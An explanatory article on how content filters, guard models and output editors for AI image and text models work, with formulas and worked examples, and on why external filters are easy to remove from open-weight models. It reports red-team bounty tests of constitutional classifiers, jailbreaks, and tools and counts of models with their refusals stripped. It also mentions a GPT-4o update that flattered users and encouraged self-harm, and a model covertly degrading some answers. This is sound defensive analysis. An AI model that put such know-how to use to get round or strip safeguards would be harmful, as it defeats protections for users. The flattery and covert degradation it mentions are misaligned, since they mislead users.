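# Content filters and output editors on AI models that others can modify: why they are easy to remove and what could make them last

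## What are content filters and output editors, and where do they sit?

A content filter is software that checks users' requests to a generative AI system, or the system's outputs, and blocks any that it scores as unsafe. An output editor changes the output, for example by blurring part of an image, rewriting a sentence or adding a watermark (a hidden, machine-detectable signal that marks content as AI-generated). Companies that run chatbots and image generators use such software to keep sexual imagery, threats, hate speech and instructions for crimes away from their users. Most of it runs alongside the model as a separate program, so whoever controls the computer running the model usually controls the filter too.

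### Models, code and the people who handle them

A generative model's weights are a large set of numbers, fixed by training and stored in a file, that determine what the model outputs for a given input. A program has to load the weights, pass the request through them and turn the result into text or pixels. The source code of that program also contains the calls to any filters. People sometimes use "source code" loosely to include the weights, but a developer can publish either one without the other.

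Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* defines an open-source model as one that comes with its weights, source code and full training data. The more common open-weight model comes without the training data and training code, but anyone can download and run its weights. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface.

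The provider is the organisation that develops a model and releases it or offers access to it. A downstream party is anyone who runs, modifies or redistributes a model that someone else made, such as a bank that installs an open-weight chatbot on its own servers or a hobbyist who uploads an altered image generator. Many downstream parties also fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further on a smaller dataset of their own. In a joint paper covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA point out that hosted models frequently come with the provider's guardrails and security monitoring, while open-weight models often reach users as bare files.

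### One request on its way through the system

Suppose someone types a request into an online image service. The text goes first to an input filter, a classifier that scores the request and blocks it if the score is too high. If the request passes, the model generates an image. An output filter then scores the image and either withholds it or lets it through. An output editor may also change the image, say by blurring a face or adding a watermark, before the user sees it. Chatbots can use the same stages for text. Many systems lack one or more of these stages, and the order can vary, since some editors work while the model is still generating. All these filters and editors are external controls, meaning they run outside the model's weights.

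Checking an image model's output is useful even when the system has already checked the request, because the wording of a request is a poor guide to the resulting image. *Safe Latent Diffusion*, by Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, collected 4,703 prompts by searching a public gallery of AI-generated images for terms related to hate, violence, sexual content and similar themes. An automatic toxicity score marked only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. But when the image model Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated ten images from each prompt with no safeguard, image classifiers flagged 39% of the images as inappropriate. An input filter that looked only for offensive words would have let nearly all these prompts through.

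Input filters have the advantage of needing less computation. El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024), in *DiffGuard*, distinguish filters that process only the prompt, filters that process only the image, and filters that compare an image with stored representations of text. They built a prompt-only filter, partly because they expected a short text to take less time and memory to process than a picture. When a system blocks a request at this stage, it also doesn't have to generate the image.

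### How an output filter works: the Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion became publicly available in 2022. Its original safety checker is an unusually clear example of how an output filter works because Hugging Face, which hosts models and publishes software for running them, made the checker's code public. According to the model's documentation, reproduced in DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-4*, the model is intended to be used with the checker.

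The checker acts after the model has generated an image. It passes the image through CLIP, a neural network that converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers in such a way that a picture and a fitting caption receive similar lists. Such a list is an embedding, and one can treat it as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The checker compares the image's embedding with 17 fixed embeddings, each of which stands for a concept that the developers wanted to block. As its measure it uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

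cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (|v| × |c|)

The value is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they stand at right angles. Each of the 17 concepts has a threshold of its own, which the developers set by hand. In the code from Hugging Face (2023), the rule comes down to this:

Block the image if cos(v, cᵢ) − tᵢ + a > 0 for at least one i from 1 to 17.

Here v is the image's embedding, cᵢ is the embedding of concept i, and tᵢ is that concept's threshold. The adjustment a is normally zero. Before the main test, the code compares the image with three other "special care" concepts. If the image is close enough to any of them, a rises to 0.01, which makes all 17 tests slightly stricter. According to a comment in the code, a higher adjustment makes the filter stronger but also blocks more benign images. When the rule applies, the program replaces the image with a black one.

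The following example uses invented numbers and only three concepts in place of 17.

| | Threshold | Image A: similarity | Image A: score | Image B: similarity | Image B: score | Image B: score with a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 0.200 | 0.180 | −0.020 | 0.195 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| Concept 2 | 0.220 | 0.230 | +0.010 | 0.210 | −0.010 | 0.000 |
| Concept 3 | 0.190 | 0.150 | −0.040 | 0.160 | −0.030 | −0.020 |

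Image A comes out black because its score for concept 2 is above zero; the low scores for the other two concepts make no difference. Image B normally passes, but if it also resembles one of the special-care concepts, the extra 0.01 pushes its score for concept 1 above zero and it comes out black too.

Similarity in the embedding space only approximates what people mean by unsafe. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (2022), the software engineer Vicki Boykis describes trying to make an illustration with dolphins for a blog post and getting a black box. She could not find out which concept the picture had come too close to, because the developers had published the 17 embeddings without their names. According to the model's documentation, the developers hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. As El Khader and colleagues recount, researchers reconstructed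 them anyway, and all 17 related to nudity, so the checker did nothing against violence and gore.

Other image classifiers also reduce a picture to numerical scores, including Q16 and NudeNet, the two behind the 39% figure above. Q16 also matches CLIP embeddings against a stored set, then converts the similarities into probabilities. NudeNet detects exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) counted a NudeNet detection in its tests only if the score reached 0.6, a threshold that someone has to choose, like the 17 thresholds of 2022.

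### Guard models for text

For text, developers often use a guard model, a classifier that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Many guard models are themselves language models. *TRACE* (2026) lists 13 guards from 2023 to 2026, all downloadable, with 0.5 billion to 20 billion parameters (weights). The best-known family is Meta's Llama Guard. According to the copy of Meta's documentation in DeepInfra's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, developers can place the guard before the main model, after it, or in both positions.

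A guard applies a policy, which describes what counts as unsafe. Llama Guard comes with a fixed list of hazard categories. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight guards that OpenAI released in October 2025, the operator writes the policy and supplies it along with the content. The model then generates a chain of reasoning and a verdict. The operator can therefore change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

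OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two drawbacks of this flexibility. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a guard that reasons from a written policy, and the reasoning takes time and computing power. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its own internal version of the guard checks. In one internal test, OpenAI gave the guards several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. The larger guard scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 Thinking.

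A verdict in words can also yield a score. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so one can take the probabilities of the two verdict words and compute

s = P(unsafe) / (P(safe) + P(unsafe)).

If a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.30 and "safe" a probability of 0.50 (invented values again), then s is 0.375. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 lets the text through, while one with a threshold of 0.3 blocks it. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe text but also blocks more harmless text. For this reason, El Khader and colleagues offered one of their classifiers in two versions, with a threshold of 0.95 to balance the two errors and 0.8 for uses where missing unsafe text would be worse.

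*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guards and a set of general-purpose language models on the same items from public benchmarks, half of them harmful and half benign. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items. Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, which flagged 32.9% of benign items on average. The items were single exchanges in English, so these rates may not hold for long conversations or other languages. *Bielik Guard* (2026) compared guards on Polish text and found that multilingual guards wrongly flagged about one prompt in six.

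Newer guards still make many mistakes. By Meta's own figures, which NVIDIA reproduces, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe outputs in English and flagged 11% of safe ones. It caught between 41% and 61% for multilingual text and for prompts with images. Meta found it roughly equal to or better than Llama Guard 3. *RealGuard* (2026), however, scored it lower than Llama Guard 3 on requests, at 65.5% versus 68.8% on F1, a measure that combines the share of unsafe items a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Meta and *RealGuard* used different test data, which may be enough to explain the difference. Larger guards are not always more accurate. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a guard with 0.3 billion parameters that came within 1.4 points of the best model in its comparison, while the largest, ShieldGemma with 27 billion, did substantially worse than several smaller ones.

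The practical effect of these rates depends on how rare unsafe content is. Suppose a chatbot produces 10,000 answers, of which 100 are unsafe. At Meta's English rates, Llama Guard 4 would catch 69 of the unsafe answers and miss 31. It would also block 1,089 harmless answers, so only about one in 17 blocked answers would be unsafe. An operator who finds this intolerable will raise the threshold for blocking and accept more misses.

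Hu expresses the choice as a cost:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

FA is the share of benign items that the filter flags, Miss is the share of harmful items that it lets through, π is the share of harmful items in the traffic, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The choice of λ can change which filter is better, as two of the general-purpose models in Hu's test show. OLMo-2-7B had a false-alarm rate of 9.8% and a miss rate of 54.1%, while Gemma-2-9B had rates of 27.2% and 7.5%. If 5% of the traffic is harmful and both errors count equally, OLMo's weighted error is 0.12 and Gemma's is 0.26, so OLMo is the better filter. If a miss counts ten times as much, OLMo's weighted error is 0.36 and Gemma's is 0.30, so Gemma is better. No single filter is best in every case, and a downstream party with other users and priorities can have a legitimate reason to want a different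 threshold from the provider's.

### Steering an image while the model generates it

A filter can only pass or block a picture. Schramowski and colleagues proposed Safe Latent Diffusion, which tries to change the offending parts so that the user still gets a picture. It relies on how a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion works. Generation starts from random noise and often takes about 50 steps. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the current picture, and the program subtracts a little of it.

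To make the picture fit the prompt, the program asks for two predictions at every step, one without the prompt, ε(z), and one with it, ε(z, p), where z is the current noisy picture in the model's compressed format. It then moves from the former in the direction of the latter. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third prediction, ε(z, S), in which S is a fixed text that lists unwanted concepts such as violence, nudity and drug use. The program steers towards the prompt and away from S:

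ε̃ = ε(z) + g × [ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ], with γ = μ × [ε(z, S) − ε(z)]

The factor g sets how strongly the prompt counts. The factor μ has a separate value for each number in the prediction. It is zero wherever the prompt's prediction exceeds the unsafe prediction by at least a threshold λ (unrelated to the λ in Hu's formula), so the picture develops there as it would have anyway. Elsewhere, μ grows with the distance between the two predictions, up to a cap of 1.

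For example, one number in such a prediction might have ε(z) = 0.10, ε(z, p) = 0.30 and ε(z, S) = 0.40 (invented values), with g = 2 and μ = 1. Without the safety term, the result is 0.10 + 2 × 0.20 = 0.50. The safety term γ is 0.30, which changes the result to 0.10 + 2 × (0.20 − 0.30) = −0.10. The prompt was pulling this part of the picture towards the unwanted concepts, and the safety term reverses its direction.

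Safe Latent Diffusion comes in four strengths. The weakest leaves the first 15 steps alone so that the composition can settle, then changes only details. The strongest intervenes from the start. Schramowski and colleagues found that a nude figure might end up in a bikini at the medium setting and in something closer to a dress at stronger ones. On their 4,703 prompts, the classifiers flagged 39% of images without it, and 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% as the strength rose. The classifiers' false alarm rate was also about 9%, so many of the images still flagged at the strongest setting may have been harmless. False alarms presumably inflate the 39% too. Researchers still use the method as a benchmark. *Concept Corrector* (2025), which also removes concepts during generation, compares its results with those of Safe Latent Diffusion at full strength.

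Safe Latent Diffusion steers the model during generation without changing its weights. The extra prediction and the subtraction are steps in the program that runs the model, so the method is as much an external control as a filter on finished outputs. It also requires a model that has learned what the unwanted concepts look like, because otherwise ε(z, S) would not provide a useful direction for steering.

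### Refusals, and who can change which control

A chatbot can also decline a request without a filter. Developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests, and this tendency is stored in the weights. It is therefore an in-weight safeguard, and anyone who copies the weights copies it too, whatever program they use to run them. A refusal from the model and a standard message from a filter can look the same to the user, but changing a filter means editing or replacing a program, while changing a trained refusal usually means changing the weights or the model's internal workings.

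Who can do either depends on the form of access. Under hosted access, the customer sends requests and receives outputs. With fine-tuning access, the customer also submits training data, but the provider trains the model and runs it on its own machines. With a licensed on-site copy, the provider delivers the weights to a particular customer under a contract. With a public download, anyone can obtain the weights. Microsoft and NVIDIA write in the paper that Help Net Security covers that once other organisations hold the weights, safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". They also note that fine-tuning can weaken a model's built-in protections without reducing its performance on tasks, which is why the bottom row of the table already differs from the others under fine-tuning access. The table assumes that an on-site customer can open the files it has received, though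 special hardware can restrict this.

| Control | Hosted access | Access to fine-tuning | Licensed on-site copy | Public download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Provider | Provider | Customer, though the contract may forbid it | Anyone who runs the model |
| Output filter, with its policy and threshold | Provider | Provider | Customer, though the contract may forbid it | Anyone who runs the model |
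| Output editor, including steering during generation | Provider | Provider | Customer, though the contract may forbid it | Anyone who runs the model |
| Trained refusals and other in-weight safeguards | Provider | Provider, and the customer through its training data, within the provider's limits | Customer, by further training, though the contract may forbid it | Anyone with the skill and computing power to modify the weights |

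## Why do they stop protecting once someone else runs the model?

Whoever runs a model decides whether its external controls run as well, so people who hold the weights can simply leave a filter out.

### The argument

Let x stand for a request, G for the generative model and F for a filter or output editor. A hosted service returns

y = F(G(x)).

The user receives y, while the unfiltered output G(x) stays on the provider's computers. Someone who holds the weights can compute G(x) on their own machine. An input filter acts on x before the model does, and Safe Latent Diffusion acts at every step of generation, but the holder of the weights can omit these as well. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that external safety tools are valuable to release alongside a model but "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the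 model.

F constrains a particular user only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- Someone else runs F and keeps G out of the user's reach.
- G is useless without F.
- The user wants F.

A public release moves control over F from the developer to whoever operates each copy of the model. Someone who downloads the model and runs it at home is both operator and user, so nobody else runs F. People who use an open-weight model through another party's service do not control F. For example, if a school installs an open-weight chatbot with a guard model and gives its pupils access through a web page, the pupils cannot switch the guard off, much like users of any hosted model, although nothing stops them from downloading their own copy of the chatbot.

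G also works without F, because the model has already finished a text or picture by the time an output filter receives it. Leaving the filter out saves computing time and ends the false alarms, so G alone is more convenient for many purposes. Even when a filter reads the model's internal calculations, the model would generate the same text without it. A developer who wants G to depend on F has to build in that dependence, for example with special hardware or by keeping part of the model on the developer's servers.

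That leaves the users who want the filter, usually including companies that offer a chatbot to their customers. It excludes people looking for the material that F blocks, who are the people the developer most wants to stop.

The filter on a licensed on-site copy is also easy to remove, because the customer runs both G and F, and G still works without F. The provider knows who the customer is and can ban removal in the contract, but it may never learn of a breach unless the contract also gives it access to logs or a right to inspect. If the weights leak, the contract doesn't bind whoever obtains them. Still, a business that pays for a model often has good reason to keep the filter running, because it has clients and regulators of its own.

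### Why a more accurate filter does not solve the problem

Suppose that people send 1,000,000 requests to copies of a released model. Of these, 20,000 would produce unsafe output by accident and come from people who have left the filter on. Another 1,000 are deliberate misuse by people who have switched it off. These figures are invented to illustrate what happens when the developer improves the filter.

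| | No filter | Filter detects 95% | Filter detects 99% | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental unsafe outputs blocked | 0 | 19,000 | 19,800 | 20,000 |
| Deliberate unsafe outputs blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe outputs that get through | 21,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Deliberate share of those that get through | 5% | 50% | 83% | 100% |

Raising detection from 95% to 99% blocks another 800 accidental outputs, which is a real benefit. It does nothing about the 1,000 deliberate ones. More generally, let A be the number of accidental unsafe outputs, M the number of deliberate ones, d the filter's detection rate, and r the share of the deliberate ones that come from people who run the model without the filter. The number that get through is

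N = (1 − d) × A + (1 − d) × (1 − r) × M + r × M.

The last term does not contain d, so N cannot fall below r × M, however accurate the filter becomes. In the table, r is 1.

The limit matters more if deliberate misuse does more damage per output, as it probably does when someone wants help with a weapon. If one deliberate output counts as much as 50 accidental ones, total harm is 51,000 units with the 95% filter and 50,200 with the 99% filter, an improvement of less than 2%. If the provider hosted the model, nobody could switch the filter off, and the totals would be 3,500 and 700, assuming the filter caught both kinds of output equally well. That assumption is generous, because people who cannot remove a filter will try to trick it. Researchers have tested at length how well hosted filters stand up to such people.

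### What a provider can do with a hosted classifier

The best-documented tests concern Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They deal with jailbreaks, prompts that get a system to produce what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works for most questions in a field, so it gives the user something close to an unprotected model.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier for requests and another for answers. They started from a "constitution", a written list of allowed content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. Language models then generated training examples for each category. The answer classifier updates its score after each token (a word or piece of a word) the model adds, so it can stop an answer partway through.

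To test a prototype, the team invited 405 people to attack it, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants had to use a single method to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and no report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. When the team required a similar level of detail to that model's, no report answered more than six. One report had looked like a success, but only because an error in the surrounding software let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Even on the provider's own machines, a filter works only if other software blocks the output it flags.

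The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so the team trained a more practical version aimed at chemical weapons. In automated tests, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic has since acknowledged that a bug bounty on these classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

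Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. They had found that some attacks disguised an answer so well that it looked harmless to a classifier that did not also receive the request. The new system judges the two together, and it works in two stages to save computing time. A linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of numbers that the model computes anyway, scores every exchange. It passes about 5.5% of traffic on to a separate classifier, built from a small Claude model. For those exchanges the final score is

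z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

This time there were eight questions. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The table compares the final system with its predecessor and two intermediate designs.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Extra computing (last generation = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
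|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system: probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. The one vulnerability they found took 30 hours, and no attack got answers to all eight questions at half detail. The saving in computing is large, but the gain in robustness is less certain than it looks in the table. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have exposed 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, attackers would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and rewards between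 tests. Outside the bounty programme, expert attackers found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Hosted classifiers can fail, but getting past them has drawbacks for the attacker, including worse answers from the model. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filter and get its normal performance.

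Persistent attackers also give a provider many chances to notice them. At the final test's average pace of about 114 attempts an hour, an attacker would make about 3,400 attempts in 30 hours. Casper and colleagues point out that the developer of a hosted model can check who its customers are, monitor for misuse and enforce its usage policy. It can close an account long before the 3,400th attempt. No one can ban a person who runs a private copy, so they can make as many attempts as their hardware allows.

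A provider can also repair a hosted filter after launch, whether it blocks too little or too much. When someone reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a hosted model from 2026, the company trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August it rewrote the biology classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, this cut the number of biology requests that were blocked and sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Users did not have to install either change and could not decline it.

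These protections depend on the provider keeping the weights to itself. A thief who copied them would be in the same position as someone who downloads a public model, but with no licence to comply with. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but warned that current security may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

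### Why a release cannot be undone

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered much of ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered and agreed with users too readily and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Users were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it could not delete existing copies or prevent their owners from sharing them.

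The comparison concerns what a developer can do about a fault and does not imply that gpt-oss-120b had one as serious as GPT-4o's. A developer cannot know at release which faults people will discover later, and it has few options afterwards. It can publish a corrected model or a better filter, which careful operators will probably install, but Bengio and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt such updates. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which significantly hinders many casual users with bad intentions, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone else has stored or uploaded elsewhere.

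Irreversible release is a particular problem for filters because attackers keep improving. In the 12 months between the two papers on constitutional classifiers, Anthropic's researchers found new kinds of attack and redesigned the system in response. A filter shipped with a model stays unchanged in each operator's copy until that operator replaces it. If the filter is public, attackers can also practise on their own copy before attacking a service that uses it. Hiding the details may not help for long, since researchers were able to reconstruct the 17 hidden concepts in Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

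For this reason, many experts no longer rely on prevention alone. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also recommends work on society's resilience to misuse. It describes open-weight models' safeguards as relatively easy to remove and the models' spread as irreversible.

### Why developers should still ship removable filters

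A removable filter is still useful. In the invented example above, the 95% filter stopped 19,000 of 21,000 unsafe outputs, even though every deliberate misuser had switched it off. An operator who does not want to show customers pornography or threats benefits from a filter that comes with the model and works from the first day. Without one, each operator has to find or build its own, and small organisations may not bother.

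Some people with bad intentions will also leave the filter on. Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model, though highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. In the formula, r may therefore be well below 1. If only 40% of the 1,000 deliberate outputs came from people without a filter, and the filter caught 95% of the rest, it would block 570 of them. The blocked outputs would mostly come from impulsive or casual attempts, which can still do serious harm, such as a teenager trying to make a sexual image of a classmate.

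Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance on developers' responsibility for the models they release. She says developers are not responsible for every misuse, but have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harms and to provide tools and guidance for reducing them. Meta declined to answer the reporters' questions about developers' responsibilities, but pointed to the protection tools it offers to people who build on its Llama models.

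The weak point in this case is the assumption about skill. Removing a filter or a trained refusal may once have required an engineer, but now people can simply download a model from which someone else has removed them. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that thousands of models with their refusals removed are available on Hugging Face. Noam Schwartz, the head of the AI security company Alice, told the broadcaster that anyone with internet access and a laptop that costs about $400 can now do a job that used to need a senior data scientist. These copies mainly remove the refusals stored in the weights. An external filter is even easier to avoid, because people who redistribute the weights need not include it.

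Ready-made unfiltered copies weaken the argument from skill much more than the argument from motive. A person who has never thought to look for an unfiltered model will keep using whatever the operator has installed, and an honest business has no reason to switch. The copies mainly help people who want unsafe output and are willing to spend an evening getting it. For that group r is probably close to 1, and it will stay there whether or not the developer ships a filter. Nobody can measure r precisely, because nobody can monitor private copies centrally. Shipping the filter still makes sense, because it takes the developer little effort and helps with accidents, as long as the developer does not count it as protection against determined misuse.

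If users can remove a filter, it also has to block few enough harmless requests that they choose to keep it. Anthropic deliberately lets its hosted classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, because a wider "safety margin" catches more of the dangerous ones, and for Fable 5 it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Customers of a hosted service can complain or leave, but they cannot turn the classifier off. If a developer shipped an equally strict filter with an open-weight model, many ordinary users would remove it out of irritation and lose its protection against accidents as well. In the example, if a quarter of the users behind the 20,000 accidental outputs removed a filter with 99% detection, it would block only 14,850 of those outputs, while a 95% filter that everyone kept would block 19,000.

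### Legitimate reasons for removing a filter

People who remove a filter, or choose a model without one, often have good reasons. Someone investigating a cyberattack, for example, may need to show the model malicious code and records of the attack, which can look much like material from an attacker. Anthropic says Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are not supposed to block benign uses such as incident response, log analysis and malware dissection, but concedes that they sometimes will.

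For other work, the provider blocks legitimate users on purpose. Security professionals break into systems with the owner's permission, and Anthropic observes that the only differences between this and a crime are who does the work and with what authorisation. A classifier that receives a few lines of text often has no reliable information about either. The company therefore expects to block such requests until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust. It has begun to limit access this way in biology, where a verification programme gives life science professionals more permissive safeguards. A hosted service can apply a different F to each group of customers. With an open-weight model, any operator, honest or dishonest, can choose F without having to prove anything to anyone.

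Users may also object to controls they cannot inspect. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Fable 5 at first deliberately gave worse answers to some requests for help developing advanced language models, without telling the user. After strong criticism, Anthropic replaced this with a visible switch to a weaker model. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can check which filters are active and also keep confidential data off other companies' servers.

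Safety research sometimes requires a model without safeguards. Researchers who want to know what a model can do have to study its unfiltered output, G(x), because a filter would hide some of its abilities. Sharma and colleagues also needed a model without safeguards to build their defence. They used one that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests, and it generated the forbidden questions and answers used to train their classifiers.

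## How often are safeguards removed in practice?

Nobody knows how often people switch off external controls, because doing so on a private computer leaves no public trace. Removing a model's trained refusals, by contrast, produces new weights, which many people upload to Hugging Face, where researchers can count them. The published figures therefore cover copies of open-weight models whose trained refusals someone has removed or weakened. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a census by the AI security company 10a Labs, explicitly excludes external filters.

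It is hard to infer anything about filters from these figures. People who download an altered chatbot probably don't run a strict filter with it. But someone using an image model that was never trained to refuse can leave out the filter without altering the model, so they won't appear in any count of altered models.

### Counting altered models

The simplest counts rely on the labels that uploaders give their models. In May 2026, WXXI News reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July, but that covers three labels. NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, put the number at more than 5,000 in September and at zero in 2023. The number may not have fallen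 by September, since "more than 5,000" is only a minimum and the counts may have used different search terms.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched the names, tags and documentation of models on Hugging Face for 18 terms that people commonly use to advertise missing safeguards. Excluding models that do not generate text, the search found 8,608 repositories (folders that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025. The terms included "roleplay", so the total may include fiction-writing models whose refusals nobody had changed. Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million models at the time, so these repositories made up about 0.4% of the total.

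A keyword search misses models whose uploaders do not mention that they lack safeguards. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to find these by mapping how 17,104 models and their training datasets derived from one another. A model derived from an unprotected model, or from a dataset full of harmful material, is probably unprotected too. They labelled some of the models by hand or from existing tags, then trained a neural network to classify the rest. The method identified 11,598 "uncensored" models in data running to March 2025.

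That total is high partly because Lin and colleagues included any model without proper safeguards, whether or not it had ever had them. The most downloaded model on their list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had almost 20 million downloads, and its developer released it without moderation mechanisms. The ten most popular models account for nearly half of all downloads in the study, and several others among them are also developers' original releases. Only 548 models were made by removing refusals from a finished model, and another 1,620 by training on harmful data or on data without refusals. Most of the others were compressed copies.

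10a Labs counted 12,360 repositories dating from January 2024 to early March 2026: 3,471 original altered models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 harmful datasets. The company first gathered 17,727 candidates through keyword searches in several languages and a full search of 15 prolific accounts. A language model, GPT-5, then sorted them and rejected 30% as false positives. No human checked the sorting, so its error rate is unknown.

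| Source | Date of the data | What the figure covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To March 2025 | Text models without proper safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | 9 September 2025 | Text-model repositories that matched a keyword | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Original altered text models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Originals, copies, blends and harmful datasets | 12,360 |
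| WXXI News | May 2026 | Models altered with one technique | More than 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | More than 6,500 |
| NCITE | September 2026 | Models altered with one technique | More than 5,000 |

Because the definitions differ, the figures in the last column can't be used to calculate a growth rate, and comparisons within a single source are safer. Sokhansanj found that the number of new altered models per month grew fastest in late 2024 and that growth had slowed by the summer of 2025, perhaps because developers were releasing fewer notable models to alter. 10a Labs found that people uploaded about 89 original altered models a month until late 2025. After someone published a tool that automated the work, the rate rose to about 338 a month, and the number of accounts that had produced at least one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

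Counting repositories overstates the number of distinct altered models because each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies, which brings the total to more than three times the number of originals. The copies still matter in practice because they need less memory and can run on ordinary computers. They are also stored in other people's accounts, and three accounts had uploaded 52% of them. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says that further copies of its 936 models persist elsewhere.

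Most altered models are fairly small. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on laptops and home graphics cards. Most of the thousands of altered models are therefore not copies of the most capable systems. About 57% derive from Western models, mainly Meta's Llama, and 38% from Chinese ones, mainly Alibaba's Qwen. The share of new uploads derived from Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has since stayed near half. 10a Labs thinks people choose Qwen mainly because it is widely available.

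### Checking the claims of the tool's creator

In May 2026, Financial Times journalists reported that they had used an automated tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, without specialist hardware (carried in the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). The tool's creator told them that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, and that he had altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

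These totals are his own, but the censuses allow a rough check. The tool accounted for about 54% of original models. At 338 originals a month, users would have made about 820 with it in the four and a half months to early March, far below 3,500. Adding 2.4 compressed copies for each original would raise the total to about 2,800, and two more months of uploads could bring it past 3,500. The creator's figure is therefore plausible if it includes copies, but looks too high if it counts only distinct models.

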